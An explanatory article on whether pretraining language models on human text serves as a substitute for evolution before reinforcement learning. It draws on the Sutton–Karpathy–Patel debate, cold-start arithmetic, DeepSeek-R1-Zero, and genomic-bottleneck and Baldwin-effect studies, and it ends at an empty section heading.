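# Pretraining on human data as a substitute for evolution in systems that learn from experience

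## The question and its background

Developers build today's leading language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Many researchers hold that pretraining does for a machine what evolution does for an animal, which is to supply a starting point for learning from experience. Others reply that a starting point taken from humans limits what the machine can later learn and discover.

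### The exchange of 2025

The question took its present form in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast episode in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Patel asked Sutton whether he agreed with the common view that imitating people has given language models a good prior, meaning a stock of reasonable ways to approach problems. On this view, a model with that prior sometimes gets answers right, and developers can then train it on its own experience.

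Sutton said that pretraining on human data does not give a system a prior. In his view, a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and a system that only imitates has no goal that could make its outputs right or wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, replied on 1 October in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that animals do not learn by copying labelled examples of the correct action. He also agreed that language models fit awkwardly with "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's 2019 essay, which holds that general methods able to exploit growing computing power end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. But he denied that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, an ability Karpathy credits to evolution. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they do have the documents on the internet, so he wrote that "Pretraining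 is our crappy evolution". He considered it one candidate answer to the cold-start problem, in which a learner that never succeeds by chance receives no reward to learn from.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel compared pretraining data to fossil fuel, an analogy he took from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The supply of both is finite, but no society could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without fossil fuel. Patel thought someone would probably eventually find a general method that needs no initial knowledge and outperforms everything before it, but he did not think this made human data useless for developing that method.

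Later that October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel raised a point in Sutton's favour. Evolution gives an animal a way of finding knowledge, he said, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy, who had made the comparison with evolution, granted that the objection had force but replied that pretraining does both. The network absorbs facts, and it also forms internal procedures for solving problems and for adapting to what it reads. He added that the facts probably hold the networks back, because they come to rely on what they remember and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

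### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining begins with text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that the human writer in fact used and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The quantity that the program tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss:

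L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens in the text, and xₜ for the token at position t. p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the network gave to the true token, given all the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, the penalty at a position is 0.69 if the network gave the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these penalties over the text.

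Patel says Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Elsewhere he compares the usual amount of training text to tens of thousands of years of human experience.

Two features of this procedure matter for the dispute. First, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue a given passage. The network can lower its loss by learning anything that improves this match, including grammar, arithmetic, the boiling point of water and the way a proof tends to run, but the formula has no separate term for whether a statement is true or an action useful. Second, the text is fixed in advance, so the network's predictions do not influence which tokens come next, a point Sutton emphasized in the interview with Patel.

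A base model is the network after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. It can generate text if a program repeatedly draws a token from its probabilities and appends that token to the text. The result is a plausible continuation of the text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer or more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

### Reinforcement learning

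In reinforcement learning, the learner observes its surroundings at each step and takes an action that affects what happens next. It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. The rule it uses to choose actions, given what it has observed, is its policy. It learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over time. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, compares this to operant conditioning in psychology, where an animal repeats behaviour that brought it a reward and drops behaviour that did not.

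The reward can be almost anything. Sutton's examples are winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel, and avoiding pain and seeking pleasure for animals in general. Many rewards arrive late, and a chess player needs to judge a capture on move twelve before the game ends. The usual solution is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. When a player takes a piece, the estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the capture immediately. Sutton also wants the learner to build a model of its world, a set of beliefs about what would follow from its actions. It can learn this model from everything it observes, not just from the reward.

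The same scheme applies to a language model. The base model is the first policy, the observation is the problem and what the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose the model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and a verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts five of them. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the steps in those five attempts more probable and the steps in the others less probable. Over many thousands of problems, the policy shifts from what a person would probably have written towards what passes the check.

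Between pretraining and RL, developers usually train the base model on a smaller, curated set of good human answers. Some of the rewards in RL come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one, and others come from running code or checking a proof. Karpathy's post gives an unflattering description of the result, in which the pretraining text is human, people curate the fine-tuning data, and engineers choose the mixture of RL tasks.

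AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, is a smaller-scale example of learning first from human data and then from experience. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by trying steps in a formal proving system, which accepted or rejected each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

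A language model's weights generally stay fixed after release. The model can still adjust to instructions and examples in its input, but the adjustment lasts only as long as they remain there. This lack of lasting learning is a large part of Sutton's complaint, and it is separate from any complaint about the model's starting point.

### Priors and learning from scratch

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability that someone gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. The data then raise or lower those probabilities. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, for whatever a learner brings to a task before it has any experience of that task. It may consist of beliefs ("objects fall when dropped"), skills such as standing up, or ways of learning, such as a readiness to attend to faces. When a developer begins RL with a base model, the prior is stored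 in the weights and can be seen in the attempts the model makes before it receives any reward.

Some of the disagreement between Patel and Sutton comes from this looseness. Patel meant a useful set of habits, while Sutton meant, more strictly, an initial belief about what is true that experience can confirm or correct.

Learning from scratch, also called tabula rasa learning, means starting from random weights and using no human examples. The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from records of human games. The term refers only to the data and the weights. People still designed AlphaZero's network and training method and gave it the rules of the game.

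Some researchers now want to apply the same approach to intelligence in general. David Silver, who worked on both programs, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to Kahn, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." It is meant to discover everything through its own experience, starting with motor skills. Huang and Lin are describing a plan and report no results.

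### Two claims that can both be true

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the paper behind much of this dispute, appeared in April 2025, five months before Sutton's interview. They argue that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot, by itself, produce superhuman ones in fields such as mathematics and science, because new discoveries lie outside the existing data. They conclude that further progress needs data that the system generates by acting in its environment. They expect this data to become the main source of improvement and eventually to far exceed human data in quantity.

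That thesis is compatible with starting from human data. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which used human proofs, as an early success, and they say that the technology of 2025 already provides a strong enough foundation. Their strongest warning about a ceiling concerns rewards based on a person's judgement of an answer before its results are known, because a rater will mark down a good idea that the rater does not understand. This limit comes from the reward, so a developer could remove it by changing the reward without changing the base model.

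It helps, then, to state separately two claims that the debate tends to run together.

The substitute claim is that pretraining can stand in for evolution. This means that RL from a base model succeeds at tasks where RL from random weights would fail with any practical amount of experience. The claim does not require next-token prediction to resemble natural selection, or a base model to resemble a newborn animal. Karpathy, who thinks the resemblance is poor, suggests that language models may relate to animals as aeroplanes do to birds.

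The ceiling claim is that a prior taken from humans puts an upper limit, called the human-data ceiling, on what a system can later learn or discover. According to the strong version, a system that starts from human data can never get beyond what humans know. On the weaker version, it can, but it will end up below a system that started without human data and had enough experience of its own.

The two claims concern different stages of the same learning process. A prior concentrates a learner's attempts on a small part of what it could do. This helps greatly early on, because those attempts are more likely to earn rewards. It may hinder the learner later if the best solutions are ones it hardly ever tries. Starting from a base model could therefore be the only practical option and still lead to worse final performance. But enough RL might remove the human influence, in which case the substitute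 claim would hold and the ceiling claim would fail.

AlphaGo began with human games and went on to beat the best human players, so the strong version of the ceiling claim is false for Go. AlphaZero, trained without human games, became stronger still. That fits the weaker version, but as Patel pointed out to Sutton, the two programs also differed in architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the human data. Neither result is much evidence about the substitute claim, because even random play in Go always produces a winner and a loser, which gives a beginner something to learn from. In most tasks, random attempts give a beginner less to learn from. Patel's example is the Mathematical Olympiad, where language models reached gold-medal standard after RL. He believes no developer could have trained those models from random weights. If he is right, that supports the substitute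 claim but leaves open how capable a different kind of learner might eventually become.

Sutton's own position allows for this distinction. Even in the 2025 interview, he said that starting with human knowledge never had to be bad, but that in practice it had always turned out badly. He guessed that the cause was psychological, because researchers get attached to the human knowledge. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the new company aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though "in practice they have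 been enemies". He was harsher at a conference in China that July, where he argued that a true superintelligence must free itself completely from human prior biases, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

Javed was more accepting of pretraining than Sutton. He told Sequoia that developers can do as much of it as they like, and his objection is that the model stops learning afterwards. Yet he would not build on existing models. He said a developer would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with Oak Lab's algorithms, because they are meant to learn how to learn while they take in knowledge.

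## Why learning from experience needs a starting point

The substitute claim rests mainly on the cold-start problem. The argument has three premises:

- In hard tasks, very few of the possible courses of action earn a reward.
- A learner with random weights acts more or less at random, so it almost never hits on one of them.
- If no attempt earns a reward, a policy-gradient method, the usual kind of RL algorithm for language models, has nothing to reinforce.

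The learner will therefore not improve unless something raises its chance of early success. Pretraining on human text is one way to do that.

### The arithmetic of a cold start

Suppose a question has one correct ten-token answer, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so its chance of producing the answer is (1/50,000)¹⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁷. At a billion guesses a second, it would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years on average.

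Some real tasks are easier than this, because several wordings may count as correct or the answer may be short. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed such numbers at random would be right on average once in a thousand tries. But the training algorithm reinforces whatever came before the right answer, and a lucky guess has no reasoning before it to reinforce. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a correct proof or a long computer program that works.

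The third premise follows from the formula for the update. The Chinese company DeepSeek sets out a widely used version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same question, gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, and computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *POPE* (2026), a paper on RL for hard problems, notes that the update on such a question is exactly zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports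 the same result for four similar algorithms, including its own.

The important quantity is therefore the probability that a group contains at least one success. For a success rate p and 16 attempts, this is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. The table also gives the expected number of successes in 5.3 million attempts if the success rate never changed. DeepSeek used about that many attempts in the training run described below.

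| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Successes in 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93% | about 800,000 |
| 1% | 15% | about 53,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 5,300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | about 5 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁷ | effectively zero | none |

Even a poor prior can be useful. A model that fails 99 times in 100 still gets a signal from about one group in seven, and each improvement makes the next success more likely. But in the bottom rows, the learner might use up its whole training budget before it has a success to learn from.

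### Zebras, web pages and fossil fuel

Karpathy applies the same argument to a body with the example of a newborn zebra. With an untrained policy, the foal would twitch its muscles at random and, he says, would not get very far. He adds that a network with billions of weights needs a rich signal to set them. Reward provides little information; Patel estimates that a language model learns on the order of one bit from each attempt, even though an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

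Pretraining avoids this cold start because the training program can use every token of text to lower the network's loss. An untrained network with 50,000 tokens to choose from starts with a loss of about 10.8 per token. Patel describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes, in which the network gets more reward the better it predicts the true token. On that description, pretraining gives the network a reward at every step instead of almost never.

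Karpathy ran into the problem himself in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse for a project called Universe. He told Patel that the attempt came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random reaches a reward so rarely that it could use enormous amounts of computing and still not learn. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and they work much better. This is one researcher's recollection, not a controlled comparison, and hardware and algorithms also improved in the meantime.

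Patel compares human data to fossil fuel. He suspects that at a large enough scale, human data stops helping much but doesn't become harmful. The comparison is weaker on that last point because an economy can stop burning coal, while RL on a base model continues from weights that human text has already shaped.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how far RL could go without worked solutions from people. It took a base model with 671 billion weights, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied RL to it directly, skipping the usual training on good human answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts for matching the known answer or passing code tests, and for using the right format, but not for how the model reasoned.

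DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew much longer, and words that tend to accompany checking, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero could already solve some problems when RL began, with an average success rate of 15.6%. If that rate applied to every problem, more than nine in ten groups of attempts would contain a correct one, but the model nearly always solved some problems and never solved others. DeepSeek credits pretraining for this starting ability. The pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

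The experiment shows that a strong base model is enough for RL to work, but not that one is necessary, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports no run from random weights. The closest thing to a control is DeepSeek's earlier work with smaller base models. Two of these, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, consistently failed to improve on the AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve.

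A small model can apparently make large gains from RL if its training has prepared it for the subject, which complicates DeepSeek's conclusion that size matters. In another DeepSeek experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the same test after about 10,000 RL updates, while the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. The result also helps address the worry that R1-Zero learned long reasoning from its pretraining text, which included some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, so it could not have learned long reasoning from them.

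### Why one small model improved and another stalled

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models given the same RL training, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Size cannot explain this difference, because both models have about 3 billion weights.

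The researchers looked for four habits in the models' output: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL began. To test whether the habits caused Qwen's greater improvement under RL, the researchers briefly trained Llama on sample solutions that displayed them, written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved under RL as much as Qwen had, even when every sample solution reached a wrong answer. When the samples had empty or placeholder text in place of reasoning, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length alone did not cause the improvement.

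The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected for these habits and rewritten in a common format, and Llama again caught up with Qwen. Training on a control text of the same size with few signs of the habits brought little improvement.

Llama solved some puzzles from the start, so it received some reward, but its successful attempts contained too little worth reinforcing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes this failure mathematically in a simplified model that has to choose the right operation at each step. If the base model chooses correctly often enough, RL strengthens the correct chain of steps. Otherwise, RL can strengthen faulty chains that sometimes reach the right answer, and training gets stuck. A useful prior therefore has to supply successes that the learner can build on.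 The experiments on Llama are good evidence that the habits matter for Countdown, which consists mostly of searching and checking, but they do not establish which habits matter in other tasks.

### How much pretraining is enough

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which RL begins to work by applying it to copies of a billion-weight model saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL could raise accuracy on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. The model had by then seen less than a three-thousandth as much text as was used for Llama 3, though its text was unusually rich in mathematics. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved depended only on the random seed, and the 18% figure comes from runs that succeeded.

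Competition problems needed more preparation. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased the gain from RL. A model four times as large started at a higher level but gained no more from RL. The best simple predictor was how often the saved copy solved a problem at least once in several tries, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same transition in chess. They pretrained models of various sizes on human games, trained them on examples of written-out move analysis, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was right. Models with lower pretraining loss played better after RL (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99), and models pretrained on more games improved faster. When total compute was small, it was best to use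 almost all of it for pretraining. The best share for RL grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. A billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, without human games. The models here depended on pretraining because they learned from all-or-nothing puzzles and had no equally weak beginner to play against. But Shen and colleagues consider it impractical for now to train a language model purely from experience, because the number of possible outputs is enormous and an untrained model almost never gets a reward.

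However, a high score before RL does not always predict the best result afterwards. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the starting model that did best on one set of reasoning tasks before RL did not do best after it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) separates two properties that a single score combines: whether the model ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can perform each component skill on its own. In tests on three small language models, some could perform every component reliably but still failed to improve, because only complete solutions were rewarded and they never produced one during training. After a modest number of examples showing how to combine the skills, RL began to improve them.

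### Other ways past a cold start

A learner needs some source of early success. Human text is one source, but a developer can instead change the reward, the tasks or the opponent.

The simplest change is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that never passed all the tests on certain programming tasks. During a warm-up period, it was rewarded for the fraction of tests it passed, and afterward only for passing all of them. Its success rate eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points. Partial credit requires a task with parts that a program can check separately, and a learner that can already get some of them right. An untrained network would rarely write a program that runs, so it would rarely earn even partial credit.

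A curriculum begins with easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never found one, even when trained with four RL algorithms, including some that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts. When the researchers mixed in networks with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard task as well, using the ordinary algorithm. Other easy networks did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to try two and stop, and with branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. A curriculum designer therefore has to find tasks that the learner already solves sometimes and that require the same skill as the hard ones.

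Curiosity rewards are a more direct challenge to the third premise. Sutton's proposed learner gets part of its reward from within, for instance for improving its predictions of the world, so it can learn a lot before it reaches an external goal. This works if exploring tends to lead to useful skills. It can fail where novelty is easy to find, as with a screen of random static that stays unpredictable however long the learner watches. Nearly every random string of tokens is also new, and rewarding novelty alone does not lead a learner from such strings to a proof.

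*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) offers some support for learning before there is any reward. Its agents first learned from the consequences of their own actions and then went through RL. On three benchmarks, including simulated shopping and household tasks, they outperformed agents that had started from imitation of expert behaviour alone. But all of the agents were built on pretrained language models, so the experience added to a human prior rather than replacing it.

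Self-play gives even a beginner some early wins, because the opponent is a copy of the learner. Self-play requires rules that decide the winner and a way to play millions of games with little compute per game. Karpathy considers Go too simple and closed to serve as a model for the real world. DeepSeek tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo on written reasoning, but text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and the company could not train a value function accurate enough to guide the search.

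Written reasoning also has no built-in check on whether an answer is correct. *CPMobius* (2026), which presents a method for training a "coach" and a "player" without outside data, describes one possible substitute. The training program treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. This reward is informative if the model is already right fairly often. Sixteen random ten-token answers would almost certainly all be different, so there would be no most common answer to reward.

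## What evolution gives an animal

Whether pretraining can substitute for evolution depends partly on what evolution supplies. An animal might inherit knowledge, such as which smells mean danger, or a learning algorithm, which is a procedure for gaining knowledge from experience. Patel took the second view in his exchange with Karpathy, and his main evidence was the size of the genome. He said that a language model's weights are in effect a finished brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain, and their DNA could not hold the details of every synapse.

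### What fits in a genome

The human genome takes about 750 megabytes to record, a quarter of the three gigabytes Patel gave. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because there are four possibilities, for a total of about 6 billion bits.

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, or connections to other neurons. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list would take:

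10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, not counting the strength of each connection. Patel's point still holds with the corrected figure.

A genome can list the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them needs only about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for building a brain instead, and such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

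But this arithmetic does not settle whether animals inherit knowledge or a learning algorithm. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is a learning algorithm: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays as well as possible. A rule that connects the smell of fox urine to a fear response could also be short, and it would count as knowledge.

### Innate behaviour, maturation and learning

Animals inherit some knowledge. Rats have an innate aversion to fox urine, and mice react defensively to a shape looming over them, which may help them escape birds of prey. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in the length and complexity of their tunnels. When foster mothers of one species raised young of another, the young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents, so they had not copied the design from their foster mothers.

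An innate ability can also appear long after birth. Maturation is development that follows the genome's building rules and depends little on what happens to the animal. Adult teeth, for example, come through years after birth without any learning. Karpathy told Patel that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills and very little for solving problems.

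Researchers can separate maturation from learning by taking away the relevant experience and seeing whether the ability still develops. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred faces when they first saw some. But a monkey has to learn each individual's face to recognize that individual.

Navigation is also partly innate and partly learned. Place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, each become active when a rat is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In rat pups, these cells form a map the first time the pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The content of the map is learned, and new place fields form whenever the rat enters a new environment.

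Some development falls between inheritance and learning. Before a mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina and help organize its visual connections. Neural activity shapes the brain, as it does in learning, but the animal's own nervous system generates this activity, which carries no information about the outside world.

Zador explains the mix of innate and learned behavior by its effect on survival. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a better final result, as it can in a changeable environment. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local groves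 are.

### The genomic bottleneck experiments

Zador calls the limited capacity of DNA a genomic bottleneck. He suspects it is useful, because wiring rules short enough to pass through it are more likely to work in new situations. He tested the idea with Shuvaev, Lachi and Koulakov in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), using a large artificial network as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome.

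The small network's only function is to generate the large network's weights. In the simplest experiment, every neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces all the weights.

Training alternates between the two networks. The large network practises its task for a while. The small network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights, though it is too small to do so exactly. It then generates a new set of weights, and the large network starts the next round from these. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the large network with its generated weights, before it had done any learning of its own.

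| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after full training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each of these tasks. In the most compressed digit network, 613 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on the digits fell to chance, so the skill depended on which neurons the weights connected. On the video game BeamRider, performance before learning remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

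A small genome can therefore pass on a good deal of skill. There was less evidence that it passed on a better ability to learn. On the photographs, the generated networks started out performing better, but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level by training from random weights. However, the researchers used the same learning rule throughout, so they could not have found a better one.

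Compression sometimes helped networks learn new tasks. The researchers took the first two layers of the photograph network, left the other layers random, and trained the result to read house numbers. It learned faster with compressed versions of those layers than with exact copies. The last two layers, which were more specific to the photographs, slowed learning. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run under stronger gravity. An exact copy of a trained network adapted slowly because it had learned tricks such as sliding the cheetah on its back. The compressed network had learned to run normally and adapted much sooner. These results give some support to Karpathy's suspicion that memorized detail can hinder a network.

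The comparison with biology is loose in two ways. Koulakov, quoted in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, puts the compression in nature at about 400,000-fold, far more than in any of the experiments. The small network also learned directly from the large network's trained weights, which amounts to inheriting what a parent learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic.

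### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence evolution even though animals do not copy what they learn into their genes. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed a way this could happen, now known as the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated the idea with a very simple simulation.

Each simulated organism has 20 possible brain connections and benefits only if all 20 are right. A separate gene controls each connection. A gene marked 1 makes the connection right from birth, a gene marked 0 makes it wrong for life, and a gene marked ? leaves it to learning. The organism sets its ? connections at random in each of up to 1,000 trials and stops if it finds the right combination.

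Evolution without learning has its own cold-start problem. The 20 connections have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none. Selection can't favor any organism over another until one with all 20 right appears by chance. Even then, that organism would probably mate with an ordinary one, and their offspring would lose the combination.

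Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the settings that Hinton and Nowlan used. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start half of all genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Only about three organisms in the first generation have no wrong gene (1,000 × 0.75²⁰ ≈ 3.2), but these can find the target by trial and error. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, F:

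F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

Here g is the number of trials the organism needed. Fitness is 20 for an organism born with every connection right and 1 for an organism that never succeeds. An organism with eight ? genes and no wrong ones needs 256 trials on average, and success on trial 256 gives a fitness of about 15. With five ? genes the average is 32 trials, and success at that point gives a fitness of about 19. The fewer connections an organism has to learn, the more offspring it tends to have. Learning thus lets selection favor organisms born with nearly the right connections, much as partial credit in RL reinforces nearly correct attempts, even though no organism passes on anything it learned.

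*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0 genes disappear within about 20 generations. By then the simulation has produced about 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need. But about 45% of the genes are still ?, and that share then seems to stay constant. Hinton and Nowlan point out that selection barely favours making the last few connections innate, because an organism learns them within a few trials. This cannot fully explain why so many ? genes remain, since nine of them still take 512 trials on average. The simulation also has no mutation, so once every organism has a ? in the same position, a 1 can never reappear there.

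For this reason, Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To find out whether learned behaviour would become innate, they ran the simulation many times, stopping each run when the population was genetically uniform or the fully innate solution had become impossible. The fully innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning, it would take over in about one run in ten million. It was also less likely to take over when they allowed organisms many more trials, because learning was then so easy that being born with the answer was hardly an advantage.

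The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it has mattered much in nature. Hinton and Nowlan say that it helps only where an adaptation would be hard to evolve without learning, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that biology has many structures that are useless until complete. If the mechanism does operate in nature, it gives a reason to expect animals to inherit both knowledge and the ability to learn. Selection would tend to build in what is hard to learn and stays the same over many generations, and animals would learn the rest from experience.

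### Evolving a network's starting weights

Philosophers have long disputed how much of the mind is innate. Nativists hold that people inherit specific mental structures, perhaps including some for language. Empiricists hold that the mind develops mostly through general-purpose learning from the senses. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer argues that the success of neural networks, which may seem to favour empiricism, is not a fair test of the two views. Engineers usually start a network from random weights and choose its learning rule by hand, which assumes empiricism from the outset. Grimmer proposes letting simulated evolution determine both the starting weights and the learning rule.

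In Grimmer's main example, a flock of birds has to identify predators. Each bird's genes fix its starting weights and its learning rule, and whenever it fails to identify an attacker, it dies with probability ε. If fₙ is its chance of failing at attack n, the logarithm of its chance of surviving all the attacks is:

log F = Σₙ log(1 − ε·fₙ)

The sum covers every attack, so selection acts on the whole course of learning and not just on the skill a bird ends up with. If each failure kills one bird in 20, a bird that fails 10 times before it masters the task has a 60% chance of surviving, while one that fails 40 times has a 13% chance, even if both become equally skilled.

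Grimmer then shows mathematically that a small genetic change can affect log F in two ways, through the starting weights or through the learning rule. Which kind of change evolution favours depends on the environment. If one generation of birds faces alligators in murky water and the next faces brown snakes on red dirt, the starting weights might evolve to detect edges or separate an object from its background. Each bird would still have to learn its own generation's predators. The learning rule could also evolve in a nativist direction, for instance by protecting certain connections so that experience cannot erase them.

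So far this is a proposal backed by derivations. Its results would depend on the environments researchers chose to simulate and on the network's architecture, which Grimmer keeps fixed for simplicity. The mathematics also allows a genotype of any size, so a test meant to apply to animals would need a genomic bottleneck. Otherwise, evolution could store far more in the starting weights than DNA can carry.

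Grimmer considers the approach consistent with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". On this reading, the essay counts against innate structure that people design by hand, but not against structure that a search finds with enough computing power.

### Sutton's case for general learning

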